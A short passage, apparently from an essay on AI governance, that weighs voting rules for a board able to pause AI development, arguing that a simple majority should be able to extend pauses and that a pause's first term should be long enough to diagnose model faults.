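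The main weakness of letting a minority start a short pause but requiring more votes to extend it is that some dangers take years to understand. A worried minority could stop the program for a month, fail to find conclusive evidence and lose the vote to extend the pause, even if it was right about the danger. Carlsmith expects that a well-coordinated world would hold back the development of superintelligence for several years. A board that thinks it may need such a long pause could let a simple majority extend a pause as often as it liked, so that a long pause would need continuing support but never a supermajority.

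The first term should also be long enough for the board to learn something. Thirty days would have been enough for OpenAI's repairs in September 2026, but perhaps not for all of Anthropic's reviews that summer. A fault in how a model reasons could take much longer to diagnose than a gap in a network.
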